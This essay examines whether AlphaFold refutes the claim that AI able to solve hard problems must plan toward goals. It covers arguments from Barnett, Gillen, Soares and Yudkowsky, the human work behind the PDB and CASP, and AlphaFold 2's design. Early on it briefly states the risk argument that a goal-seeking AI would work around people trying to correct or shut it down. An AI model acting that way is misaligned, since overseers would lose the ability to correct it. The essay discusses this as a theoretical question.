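# Did people do the planning behind AlphaFold? Human-designed pipelines and the claim that capable AI must pursue goals

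## What is the claim that hard problems need goal-directed planning, and why does AlphaFold trouble it?

AlphaFold is an artificial intelligence system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its chemical units. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, developed it. Five years after AlphaFold 2 was published, Outeiral (2026) called it the most significant advance in computational biology this century.

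AlphaFold also figures in a dispute about the dangers of AI. Some AI safety researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hold that a system able to solve sufficiently hard problems must plan, meaning that it must predict the results of its possible actions and choose those that lead to some target. Much of the case for expecting trouble from advanced AI rests on this claim, the planning thesis, because a machine that steers towards a target has a reason to get around anything in its way, including people who want to correct it or switch it off. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, identifies this kind of planning as the foundation of that case.

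AlphaFold looks like a counterexample to the claim that hard problems need goal-directed planning, because it solved a famous scientific problem and nothing about it suggests a planner. One reply is that people did the planning when they chose the problem, gathered the data, ran the contest that measured progress and decided what the system would learn to get right.

### Planning from a target outcome

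The technical term for this planning is consequentialist cognition, which means choosing actions or plans by predicting their outcomes and preferring those that lead to a target outcome. The term does not refer to consequentialism in ethics, the theory that judges acts by their results.

One driver crossing town has memorised a list of turns, while another has learned the street map. On an ordinary day both arrive on time. When a burst pipe closes a road on their usual route, the driver with the list is stuck, while the driver with the map pictures a few other routes, estimates where each comes out and how long it takes, and picks one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use a similar pair of drivers in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their terms, the driver with the map has a model of the world, a search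 through possible plans, and something that evaluates the predicted results.

They treat this as a matter of degree. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely because it predicts nothing. A digger wasp sometimes does somewhat better. She drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that he had moved the cricket a few inches while a wasp was inside, and that she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three rounds.

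A process that makes no forecasts can also produce results that look planned. Natural selection is the standard example, and Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classes it as "pseudoconsequentialist". The same entry separates planning within one small domain from planning that crosses domains. A chess program searches over moves on a board. A more general planner could work out how a move would help it win a tournament, rent a car with the prize money, and drive to a supermarket to buy milk. The worry about AI concerns general planners, since a chess program is not dangerous.

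### The argument from unforeseen obstacles

Barnett and Gillen (2024), two MIRI researchers writing independently of the institute, make the most explicit argument for the planning thesis in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. They start from the tasks people will want done and work back to the kind of machine that could do them.

They reserve the phrase "hard task" for a task with four properties:

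- It has a large search space. Success takes many actions, and only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions succeed.
- It is outcome-oriented. People have to specify it by its result, because they do not know the steps.
- It is novel, so the system must do things that its initial training did not teach it.
- It is diverse, calling on a wide range of skills.

Their examples are curing cancer, the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A task does not qualify just because people find it difficult. Barnett and Gillen also grant that an AI can be quite safe while doing some valuable work that lacks these properties, such as writing fairly simple code.

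The argument that hard problems need a planner rests on the second property. Someone with exact instructions for baking a cake can just follow them, but without instructions they have to work out the steps themselves. Curing cancer is like baking without instructions. We can describe a successful treatment as one that removes all the cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but nobody can write down the actions that would produce it.

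People working on hard problems run into obstacles that nobody foresaw. An engineer designing a fusion rocket might test the steel, find it inadequate, and have to renegotiate with the supplier or find another. Scientists on the Manhattan Project faced integrals too complicated for existing techniques, so they invented Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. Good solutions to these two problems have almost nothing in common except that each keeps the project moving toward its intended result. Barnett and Gillen therefore think that a description of the required behaviour has to mention that result, because every other description fails as the obstacles become more varied.

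Barnett and Gillen argue that a system could not carry ready-made responses to everything, because preparing them would take far too much computation. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that a project meets twenty obstacles in turn, that each can take five forms, and that the right response depends on everything that has happened so far. A complete table of responses would have to cover $5^{20}$ possible histories of the project, or about 95 trillion. A system that waits to see each obstacle before working out a response has only twenty problems to solve. The table also has no response to a kind of obstacle that its makers never thought of, whereas a system that stores the desired outcome can at least try something. Barnett and Gillen conclude that a system that reliably succeeds at hard tasks must be able to recognise which actions lead to success and work out its strategies as it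 goes.

Barnett and Gillen also offer a formal criterion for a goal that concerns outcomes. Let $a$ stand for the early actions, $s$ for the later state of the world and $g$ for whether the goal was achieved. The goal is consequentialist if

$$MI(a_{0..t};\ g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $MI$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. Someone who already knows the outcome learns almost nothing more about success from learning which actions led to it. "Always act kindly" fails this test because kindness is a property of the actions themselves. Barnett and Gillen call such a rule a constraint, and they expect powerful systems to have constraints as well as goals. They also don't require perfect planning. A walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from a fall is robust to only some obstacles.

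Barnett and Gillen's conclusion is about behaviour. They argue that capable systems will be "well described as taking actions in order to achieve goals", and they expect the systems' internals to be messy. The planning thesis is stronger, because it requires that some process of predicting and preferring actually takes place. The premise that nobody can prepare responses to the obstacles in advance connects the two claims. This premise is convincing for the Manhattan Project, but much less so for a task in which every obstacle is of one kind and thousands of worked examples already exist.

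### Wanting, in the behaviourist sense

Soares had reached much the same view in 2023, starting from language models. People were saying that systems like ChatGPT did not seem to want anything, and were asking when those who had predicted goal-seeking machines would admit they were wrong. Soares pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and argued that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

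He was using "want" in what he called the behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it reliably brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. In an example he borrowed from Yudkowsky, an ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but one that ejected oranges, went to the pantry for apples and found itself a power socket would, and we could say so without any theory of its feelings. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene in a system to distinguish mechanisms that store goals from behaviour that only appears goal-directed.

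Under this definition of wanting, the link to long tasks is close to a tautology, as Soares himself said. A system that switches to a new target at every setback will not reach distant ones. His more contentious claim, for which he admitted giving even less argument, was that a trained system might not end up wanting the outcome its makers trained it towards. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they came to want good food, warmth and admiring friends, and eventually invented birth control.

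The thesis has since become part of MIRI's public case. MIRI's *The Problem* equates solving problems over a long time horizon with goal-oriented behaviour. Its small example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics with every move but keeps playing for checkmate whatever its opponent does. MIRI calls goal-orientation "very close to necessary" for superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. Earlier in the same document, MIRI uses protein structure prediction as an example of how quickly machines can overtake human experts, but does not present it there as a case of goal-oriented behaviour.

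Yudkowsky and Soares restate the thesis in *Learning to Want*, one of the resources for their book. They write that building AIs that can do "sufficiently impressive things" will tend to make the AIs want things, where wanting again means steering reliably towards certain outcomes. Another resource, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Anyone can check a prediction objectively against what happened, so two excellent predictors will tend to agree. Steering has no such standard, and two equally brilliant generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, steer towards opposite results.

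Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope, which that division invites, of building a powerful AI that only predicts. They argue that superhuman prediction of the physical world sometimes requires developing a theory, designing an experiment to check it, discovering halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets, and changing course. They count all of this as steering, along with choosing which thoughts to think in which order. AlphaFold is hardest to reconcile with this part of their view, because it predicts a feature of the physical world extremely well and has never designed an experiment.

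*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* allows exceptions to the thesis. It says that Alzheimer's disease might be solved by some simple drug discoveries, made by AIs that merely have better intuitions about drugs than people do. It suggests that cancer is more likely to need something stronger, and that ageing seems to need an AI that is dogged and strategic. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) describes a science AI that learns only medical facts and might, with extraordinary care, stay weak and narrow enough to be safe, though MIRI imagines that even this one would need "reasonably general prediction and steering capabilities". The word "sufficiently" in the thesis therefore sets a threshold, and how badly AlphaFold damages the thesis depends partly on which side of it protein structure prediction lies.

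### Protein structure, and how a machine learns to predict it

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. A typical chain has a few hundred of them and folds into a particular shape in a living cell. The protein's structure is that shape, given as the positions of its atoms. Biologists and drug designers want to know the structure because it governs what the protein can do, such as which other molecules will fit against it. The sequence of amino acids is easy to read from the gene, but measuring the structure can take months or years of laboratory work.

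For many proteins the sequence determines the fold, so a computer should in principle be able to predict the fold from the sequence. But a protein has too many possible shapes to try each one. If each unit in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have $3^{100}$ possible shapes, roughly 5 followed by 47 zeros. Simulating the forces between the atoms avoids trying every shape, but takes enormous amounts of computing time. *Predicting protein structure doesn't necessarily say much about function*, in Chemistry World, said that, not long before, a list of the "holy grails of chemistry" would probably have included solving this problem.

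AlphaFold avoided the difficulty. According to Chemistry World's *Exploring AlphaFold's knowledge of energy landscapes*, it uses associations between sequences and known structures, which it generalises to proteins whose structures nobody has measured; its predictions now cover more than 200 million proteins. It learned those associations through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve the model's answers to worked examples. Training reduces the score given by a loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors. A benchmark is a common test researchers use to compare systems.

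The worked examples came mostly from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) reported that it held more than 180,000 structures. The benchmark was CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

### The counterexample and the pipeline reply

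With these pieces in place, the case against the planning thesis takes four lines.

1. Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence was a sufficiently hard problem.
2. AlphaFold solved it.
3. AlphaFold does not carry out consequentialist cognition.
4. Therefore a system can solve a sufficiently hard problem without consequentialist cognition, and the planning thesis is false.

The third premise is plausible on its face, since AlphaFold takes in a sequence and outputs a structure. It does not choose which protein to study, order a measurement when the evidence is weak, or try to recover its answer if somebody deletes the file. In Soares's sense, it wants nothing, at least in the world outside the computer. The network might still search internally for good structures, and we can only find out by examining how it works.

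The first premise is also open to objection because "hard" is ambiguous. The problem resisted researchers for about fifty years, yet it fits Barnett and Gillen's definition of a hard task poorly. It has something of a large search space, since there are vastly many possible shapes, and something of outcome-orientation, since for a long time nobody knew a procedure for finding the right one. But the question is the same for each new protein, and a single skill answers it. A defender of the thesis could reasonably say that AlphaFold never did a hard task in the relevant sense. The thesis would then not cover one of the major scientific advances of the century, and it would remain unclear how many further advances it would also leave out.

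The pipeline reply targets the second premise. On this view, a pipeline solved the problem. It runs from choosing the problem to using the answer, and it includes people as well as the trained network. People picked the problem because they judged that structures were worth knowing and that sequences might be enough to predict them. They produced the data by measuring structures one at a time and depositing them in the PDB. They ran the contest that showed researchers which methods worked, and they designed the loss function, a formula for what counted as a better answer. In each case, according to this reply, somebody took a step because they foresaw that it would help bring about a result. Inventing a method of structure prediction also fits the definition of a hard task far better than running the finished method does, since the inventors faced unfamiliar obstacles and needed many different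 skills.

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly distinguish what a machine does from what its engineers do. In their thermostat example, the engineer, not the thermostat, predicted what would happen when the heater came on at 70°F. They make the same distinction for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They say Deep Blue searched through the chess moves itself, but only its engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion.

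Separating the levels this way can lead to two opposite conclusions about the pipeline reply. One is that the reply saves the planning thesis, because solving the protein problem did take planning, and critics missed it by looking only at the network. On this view, an AI that did the whole job by itself, with nobody to choose the problem or notice when an approach had failed, would also have to do the planning.

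On the other view, the defender has conceded the critics' point by agreeing that AlphaFold is powerful without having goals of its own. If people can supply the goals while components without goals supply the ability, then tool AI might deliver much of what people hope for from advanced AI. Tool AI answers questions or performs bounded tasks for people and does not itself pursue outcomes in the world, so the argument for danger, which assumes a machine with its own goals, would not apply to it.

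The reply is also too broad if any human purpose behind a machine counts as planning. Even a hammer is made for a purpose, so no machine could then count against the planning thesis, and the thesis would rule nothing out. The reply has force only if people working on AlphaFold found ways past obstacles that nobody foresaw, which is the work Barnett and Gillen think needs a planner, and if AlphaFold's success depended on that work. Finding out takes a history of what those people did, and experiments that show how much worse the predictions get when a part of what they supplied is removed.

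## What did people contribute before AlphaFold was trained?

When DeepMind started work on protein structures in 2016, other people had been working on the problem for about sixty years. They had found good reason to think it could be solved, measured more than 100,000 structures, and set up a contest to test prediction methods. Under the pipeline reply, all of this counts as planning. Whether it was planning depends on what these people decided and what they expected to come of it.

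### The problem

In the mid-1950s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen put proteins into solutions that unfolded or misfolded them, and found that they returned to their proper shapes by themselves. He concluded that the chain of amino acids contains the instructions for its own folding, so it should be possible to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Making that prediction became known as the protein folding problem (Saplakoglu, 2024, *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It*).

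Anfinsen gave later researchers a reason to believe that a protein's sequence holds enough information to predict its structure, although he was not working towards a prediction machine himself. Without that belief, few of them would have spent decades looking for a method. His hypothesis has exceptions. Some proteins switch between very different folds while keeping the same sequence, but researchers know of only about 100.

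DeepMind's decision to work on protein folding was a deliberate plan. Demis Hassabis, one of the company's founders, had had the problem on his list for AI since the 1990s. In March 2016 he was in Seoul watching the company's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. He thought of Foldit, an online game in which people who knew no biology folded proteins by hand, often quite well. If a program could capture the intuition of Go masters, he reasoned, another might capture that of Foldit players. In an interview for Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he said the project began roughly the day after the team came home.

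In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: an enormous space of possible answers, a clear measure to optimise against, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Sosnick (2023) had already matched these criteria to protein structure. There are too many possible folds to search, the PDB offered over 100,000 examples to learn from, and anyone can measure how closely a predicted structure resembles the real one. The number of possible folds is a fact about proteins, but other people had produced the examples and agreed on how to score predictions.

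Hassabis's list is probably tidier than his reasoning was in 2016, but an outsider's account agrees with it. John Moult, the computational biologist who co-founded the CASP contest, told Scientific American in August 2026 that DeepMind chose a problem where it could "show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way", both to itself and to the world (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*). So the company's leaders compared possible projects by their likely results, and they chose this one partly because they would be able to tell whether it had worked.

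They had to make the choice again two years later, in 2018, when Hassabis asked the team whether they were really going to go after a solution. If not, he said, they should find problems where they could have a big impact. They decided to go on. A few months later, at the CASP meeting, DeepMind learned how far ahead its first AlphaFold had finished. About six months after that, the team concluded that the existing design would never be accurate enough to help biologists, and they started over.

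For the next six months to a year, the new system was much worse than the old one. A team that always kept whichever version scored higher would have abandoned the rebuild. Hassabis told Scientific American that he had seen earlier DeepMind projects go through a similar "valley of death" and recover. The people on the team kept working toward a distant goal despite worse scores, having found that their first approach would not reach it. Barnett and Gillen's argument is about this kind of work, and the episode is good evidence for the pipeline reply.

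### The data

Max Perutz and John Kendrew at Cambridge spent more than two decades measuring the first protein structures, those of haemoglobin and myoglobin, which carry oxygen. They used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers crystallise a protein, fire X-rays through the crystal, and work out the atoms' positions from how the rays bend.

Helen Berman was a doctoral student in Pittsburgh when the first few protein structures came out. For an examination, she proposed looking for patterns that connect the sequences of known proteins to their shapes. One examiner told her that the experiments could not possibly work, and she later agreed with him. But she remained interested in the question, and answering it would require collecting all the structures in one place. She told the historian Zierler (2020), in *An Interview with Helen Berman*, that she began talking to people about a data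 bank in 1966. She thought there were no more than five structures to put in it.

The PDB opened in 1971 as a joint project of the Cambridge Crystallographic Centre in Britain and Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Saplakoglu gives figures for its growth:

| Year | Structures available |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 7 |
| 1984 | 152 |
| 1992 | 747 |
| 2012 | more than 76,000 |
| about 2018, for training AlphaFold | more than 140,000 |

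When Zierler asked Berman what she had hoped the archive would do, she named structure prediction first, ahead of drug design and a better understanding of cells. Her answer is less likely to be hindsight because she gave it in April 2020, months before anyone outside DeepMind knew how good AlphaFold 2 was, and because her examination proposal had also been about the relationship between sequence and structure. She did not claim to have known that the archive would work, saying "I just believed in it."

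Her bet was also deliberately open-ended. One of her mentors, the Nobel laureate Barry Blumberg, collected blood samples from around the world without knowing what he was looking for, and eventually found something. Berman took from him the view that if you gather all the data, discoveries will follow. She called herself an enabler who wanted to make things possible that were "well beyond what my own head can do".

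Some of the decisions that mattered most to AlphaFold were about file formats. The early PDB stored structures as plain files with too little information about each one. In the early 1990s Berman joined a committee working out how to define such data so that computers could read them. Paula Fitzgerald, of the drug company Merck, led the work on biological structures as a volunteer in the evenings. After Berman took charge of the PDB in 1998, her group converted the whole archive to the new format. The blog post *The success of protein structure prediction software depended on the solved structures* (2024) quotes Berman's view that AlphaFold would have been extremely difficult without the PDB, because expert curators had checked the data and machines could read all of it.

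The archive also depended on researchers depositing their results. Structural biologists had shared data from early on, but deposition became compulsory only later. In the article *AlphaFold*, Birney, a director of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, writes that crystallographers themselves came to insist on it, and researchers eventually had to deposit a structure in order to publish it. Berman connected the change to AIDS. As she remembered it, somebody from the US National Institutes of Health called in 1982, when an epidemic seemed to be coming, to ask how the agency could ensure that data from research it paid for would be available. Committees drew up guidelines, and even drug companies began to release structures. The people behind these changes had a clear purpose, but it was to develop treatments for HIV rather than to make AlphaFold possible.

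Nobody ever drew up a budget for the whole PDB, but Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* reports an expert estimate that recreating it would cost $15 billion. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, said in the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026) that one structure typically took about a year and perhaps $100,000. At that price, the 140,000 structures available to DeepMind would have cost $14 billion. The two figures are close, but they may not be independent, since the obvious way to arrive at the $15 billion estimate is to multiply a typical price by the number of structures. DeepMind got the structures for free, and no company would have paid to produce them to train a model like AlphaFold.

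AlphaFold also needed sequences without known structures, which were far more numerous. BioRN, a life-science network, lists UniProt and MGnify as public sources that DeepMind used besides the PDB. UniProt catalogues known proteins, and MGnify collects genetic material that researchers have recovered from whole communities of microbes. The sequences help because related proteins in different species are natural variations of the same basic protein. If two amino acids tend to change together across hundreds of relatives, they probably touch in the folded protein.

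Biologists had known this for decades but could not make much use of it. In the early 2010s, only 20 to 24 per cent of the contacts they predicted this way were right. They then found and corrected an error in their statistics, long understood by statisticians, that was producing false contacts. Accuracy rose to 47 per cent by 2016 and 70 per cent by 2018. DeepMind's 2021 paper, republished on HackerNoon as *AI Can Now Predict Protein Shapes With Near Perfect Accuracy*, credits the growth of the PDB and the "explosion of genomic sequencing" among the advances behind the approach.

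### The contest

Moult trained as a crystallographer and then moved into computation, where researchers regularly published papers claiming to have solved the protein folding problem. He did not trust these claims. He did not think his colleagues were crooks, but he told Saplakoglu that they were working in a virtual world, where they could write their own rules when those of the natural world did not give the right answer.

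John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis set up CASP, which first ran in 1994, to make protein structure prediction more rigorous. Laboratories that have recently solved a structure, but not yet published it, give it to the organisers, who release only the protein's sequence. Research groups submit predicted structures, using any method they like, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. Everyone then meets to hear the results. At the early meetings, in an old chapel in California, Moult encouraged the audience to stamp on the wooden floor when speakers made overblown claims, and they often did.

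The contest depends on the answers being secret. A researcher who already knows a structure can, without meaning to, adjust a method until it gives that structure, and then mistake the fit for a prediction. The danger is greater for a system that learns from examples, because it may have trained on the answer. Using unpublished structures prevents both problems. A target could still closely resemble something already in the PDB, so the organisers also work hard to find proteins unlike the known ones.

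CASP's main measure is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors' software lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds what percentage of the amino acids lie within a certain distance of their true positions. It does this for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the radius of an atom) and takes the average:

$$\mathrm{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

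Here $P_1$, $P_2$, $P_4$ and $P_8$ are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms. Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids and a prediction puts 60 of them within 1 angstrom, 75 within 2, 85 within 4 and all 100 within 8. The prediction's score is $(60 + 75 + 85 + 100)/4 = 80$.

Suppose another prediction gets half the protein exactly right and puts the other half 20 angstroms out of place. All four percentages are 50, so the score is 50. The average error would be 10 angstroms, which sounds like a complete failure even though half of the structure is perfect. Somebody had to decide that a half-right structure deserves credit, and they built that decision into the score through their choice of distances.

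In the blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020), a biologist who had been working on the same problem, explains roughly what the scores mean. Random predictions score around 20. A score of 50 means that the general arrangement of the chain is right, and a score of 70 means that this arrangement is accurate. Scores above 90 require the small details to be right too. Moult had always regarded a score of 90 as solving the problem.

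For a long time, nobody came close to predicting protein structures accurately. Moult said "random" was a good word for the first entries. David Baker's program Rosetta pulled ahead of the other entries in 1998, but his group later reported that players of Foldit, a game it released in 2008, could beat Rosetta. On the hardest targets, the best group's median score was still only about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020.

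AlphaFold 2's median score across all the 2020 targets was 92.4. AlQuraishi had expected the field to reach scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, while its predecessor had been best for about a third, and five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. AlQuraishi had worried that it might have been an easy year, but the organisers checked and found the targets harder than those of the previous few contests.

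Founding CASP, a contest devoted entirely to prediction, took foresight, but Moult and Fidelis did not need to know which method would work. They gave the field a way to recognise a good method and left about a hundred laboratories to try whatever they liked. With a trustworthy test, a field can make much progress by trial and error, and it needs less planning than if nobody could tell good ideas from bad ones until the end. Part of CASP's value was therefore that it reduced the need for planning, though proponents of the pipeline reply tend to count it as one more piece of human planning.

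Before the 2020 CASP contest, DeepMind's team also tested AlphaFold 2 on about 50 papers from leading journals in which researchers had measured a new structure and learned something from it about how the protein works. The predictions came close to the published structures but lacked the details behind those insights. Jumper said it was like finishing a race and finding out that you still had half of it to run. The team spent another six months on improvements. People decided that the predictions were still no use to biologists by asking what they were for, a judgment that a system trained to reduce a loss function could not have made.

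### Who was aiming at prediction?

The pipeline reply holds only if people took these steps with the result in mind. But people mostly determined the protein structures, by far the most expensive contribution, without that result in mind.

Doctoral students often spent four years or more on a single protein, usually because they were interested in it. In 1965 David Phillips worked out the structure of lysozyme, an enzyme that the immune system uses against bacteria. In 1971 Louise Johnson was modelling phosphorylase at Oxford. It was the largest protein anyone had attempted, and she had to climb a ladder inside a two-storey viewing box to model it. Neither could have intended to supply a training set for deep neural networks, because researchers did not learn to train those reliably until the early 2010s.

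Crystallographers did plan. As a student working on the crystal structures of sugars, Berman told her supervisor that she had been stuck on one for months and wanted to give it up. "That's the first time you've ever failed," he said. This made her so angry that she went back to work on it, and she solved it two or three months later. She wanted something in the behaviourist sense, but what she wanted was to solve that one structure. If the same is true of most of the 140,000 proteins, AlphaFold learned from the results of many plans that had nothing to do with it.

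Some people did collect data with prediction in view, although they were thinking of a different method. From 2000 to 2015, the Protein Structure Initiative guided the discovery of thousands of new structures, chosen to explore systematically the shapes that proteins can take. At the time, one of the better ways to predict a protein's structure was to adjust the known structure of a related protein, which works only if the archive contains one. Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers* quotes a researcher, Carnevale, who says that this approach succeeded because the community saw that it had to "explore the right regions of protein-sequence space" as well as make the PDB bigger. A few thousand structures are a small part of 140,000, but these matter more than their number suggests because planners chose them to fill gaps.

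Laboratories also helped structure prediction advance by giving CASP unpublished structures, though not always because they wanted the programs to succeed. Anastassis Perrakis, who contributed several, joked to Saplakoglu that he loved seeing the programs fail.

The sequences are the hardest case for the pipeline reply, because people recorded the useful information in them but nobody planned it. Biologists sequenced genomes for many reasons, few of them related to folding. The useful information is the pattern of amino acids changing together, which arose because natural selection eliminated proteins that no longer worked.

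A defender of the reply could argue that the crystallographers' planning counts whatever its purpose, because AlphaFold would not exist without their work. AlphaFold did depend on them, but it also depended on the people who built the X-ray machines, and a reply broad enough to count those people is open to the objection about the hammer. A more careful version counts only those who were aiming at prediction. That still includes Berman, Moult, the Protein Structure Initiative and DeepMind, but it means treating most of the data as something the planners found rather than made.

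Jumper's own account fits this version. As a graduate student, around 2012, he already suspected that the PDB held enough structures to solve the problem. "I believed that the data were sufficient," he told Saplakoglu, but "the ideas weren't". The two AlphaFolds later supported this view, since by his account they trained on exactly the same data and finished about 30 GDT points apart. "We got lucky," he said, looking back. "We met the problem at the time it was ready to be solved." It was not all luck, because Hassabis had looked for a problem in that condition. But DeepMind's foresight was largely in noticing that work other people had done for their own reasons was now enough to learn from.

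## What does AlphaFold do between the sequence and the structure?

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Nielsen (2023) counts 93 million of them in *How is AI impacting science?* DeepMind's researchers wrote the program, and training determined the numbers. According to the pipeline reply, people did the planning. Whether that is right depends on what the researchers specified, what training added, and whether the finished network does any planning of its own.

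ORF8, a 106-amino-acid protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, was a target in the 2020 CASP contest. It is a good example to follow because AlphaFold 2 needed almost all of its network to predict the protein's structure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains the design and includes a video of how the predicted structure of ORF8 changed as it passed through the network.

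### Finding the protein's relatives

Before the network runs, two standard search programs look through databases for proteins whose sequences resemble ORF8's. The researchers built one of the databases for this purpose, sorting about 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families. They tuned the searches to miss as few relatives as possible, even though this let in some unrelated proteins. The training examples also contained such mismatches, so the network could learn to handle them.

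The search programs line up the results in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. If the PDB holds structures of related proteins, AlphaFold can use up to four of them as hints.

The alignment contains clues about which amino acids touch. Suppose a protein's four known relatives differ at three positions. Lysine carries a positive charge and glutamate a negative one, while alanine and serine carry none.

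| Relative | Position 20 | Position 48 | Position 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lysine (+) | alanine | glutamate (−) |
| B | lysine (+) | serine | glutamate (−) |
| C | glutamate (−) | alanine | lysine (+) |
| D | glutamate (−) | serine | lysine (+) |

Positions 20 and 75 always carry opposite charges. Natural selection would explain this if the two amino acids touch in the folded protein, because opposite charges attract and help hold the fold together. A mutation that turns the lysine at position 20 into glutamate puts two negative charges side by side, and they repel each other. Organisms with that mutation tend to die out unless a second mutation puts a lysine at position 75. If the two amino acids were far apart, the effect of one mutation would not depend on the other, and every combination would turn up, as it does for positions 20 and 48.

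Four relatives are far too few in practice. C and D might have inherited both changes from a single ancestor, in which case the double change happened only once and could be a coincidence. Positions can also vary together without touching. If position 20 touches 75 and 75 touches 90, then 20 and 90 will tend to vary together even if they are not in contact. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and that adding more beyond about 100 helped little.

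Earlier programs reduced the alignment to a measure of how strongly each pair of positions varied together. The first AlphaFold did this too, as AlQuraishi explained in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. AlphaFold 2 keeps the sequences themselves, and its designers did not specify which statistic it should compute. During training, they hid some of the entries in each alignment and scored the network on filling them in. A network does this better if it has learned which positions vary together, so the designers had good reason to expect that it would learn this.

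### The Evoformer

The network contains two tables. One is the alignment, with each letter converted into a list of numbers. The other, the pair table, has a cell for every pair of amino acids in the protein, so for ORF8 it has 106 × 106, or 11,236, cells. By the end, each cell will hold information about how the two amino acids lie in relation to each other. At the start, it holds little more than which amino acids they are and how far apart they sit along the chain. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026), which rebuilds the network in about 8,000 lines of readable code, points out that the pair table begins with no evolutionary information.

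The two tables then pass through 48 blocks of computation, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer. In each block, the alignment updates the pair table, so evidence that two positions vary together reaches the cell for that pair. The pair table also influences the alignment by changing attention, the weight the network gives to each position when it combines information from different positions in a sequence. If the pair table suggests that positions 20 and 75 are close, the next calculation on the alignment can give more weight to how they vary together.

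Another part of each block concerns triangles. If amino acid A is 5 angstroms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can be at most 11 from C. A programmer could enforce this as a rule. DeepMind's researchers instead arranged the calculation so that the cell for A and C receives information from the cells for A and B and for B and C, and let training determine how to use it. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper before publication, saw a general lesson in this. He wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that knowledge about proteins went into the design as patterns of information flow, whereas many groups, including his own, had been trying to impose the geometry as mathematical constraints. John Jumper agreed, saying in his 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk that the most important thing the team did within the architecture was to change which units communicated and how.

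### Placing the amino acids in space

The structure module comes next and produces the first coordinates. It starts with all 106 amino acids at the same point, facing the same way, which no protein could do. Jumper called this "black hole initialization". The module then moves and turns each amino acid eight times, using the same learned numbers each time.

The designers deliberately left the amino acids unjoined during these moves. Jumper explained the choice by comparing a protein to a robot arm. A chain of 300 amino acids has about 900 joints, and turning a joint near one end swings everything beyond it, so a program that respects the chain has to work in many small steps. If the program treats the amino acids as a gas of separate pieces, each can go straight to its place, and the job takes perhaps four or eight steps. The designers knew that neighbouring atoms in the chain are about 1.3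 angstroms apart, but they did not build that into the moves because, as Jumper put it, "the data would scream at it". A final clean-up with conventional physics software removes small distortions but does not make the structure more accurate.

The network then runs three more times, each time taking its previous output, including the structure, as an extra input. The paper calls this recycling. Jumper gave two practical reasons for it. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of work however hard the protein is, so more layers might help with the hard ones. But adding layers would have needed more memory than the researchers' processors had, and rerunning the same layers did not.

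AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its predicted structure is, giving every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Training checks both the network's coordinates and its confidence against the measured structure, so it learns to predict its own errors. AlphaFold makes a separate estimate for pairs of amino acids. The University of Virginia's *Confidence Metrics* defines this as the expected position error at one amino acid when the predicted and true structures are aligned on another. A biologist can use it to see when two halves of a protein are each reliable but their arrangement is uncertain.

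### What counts as an error

The loss function is hard to define. If it measured only how far each atom was from its true coordinates, a perfect structure that was upside down would get a terrible score.

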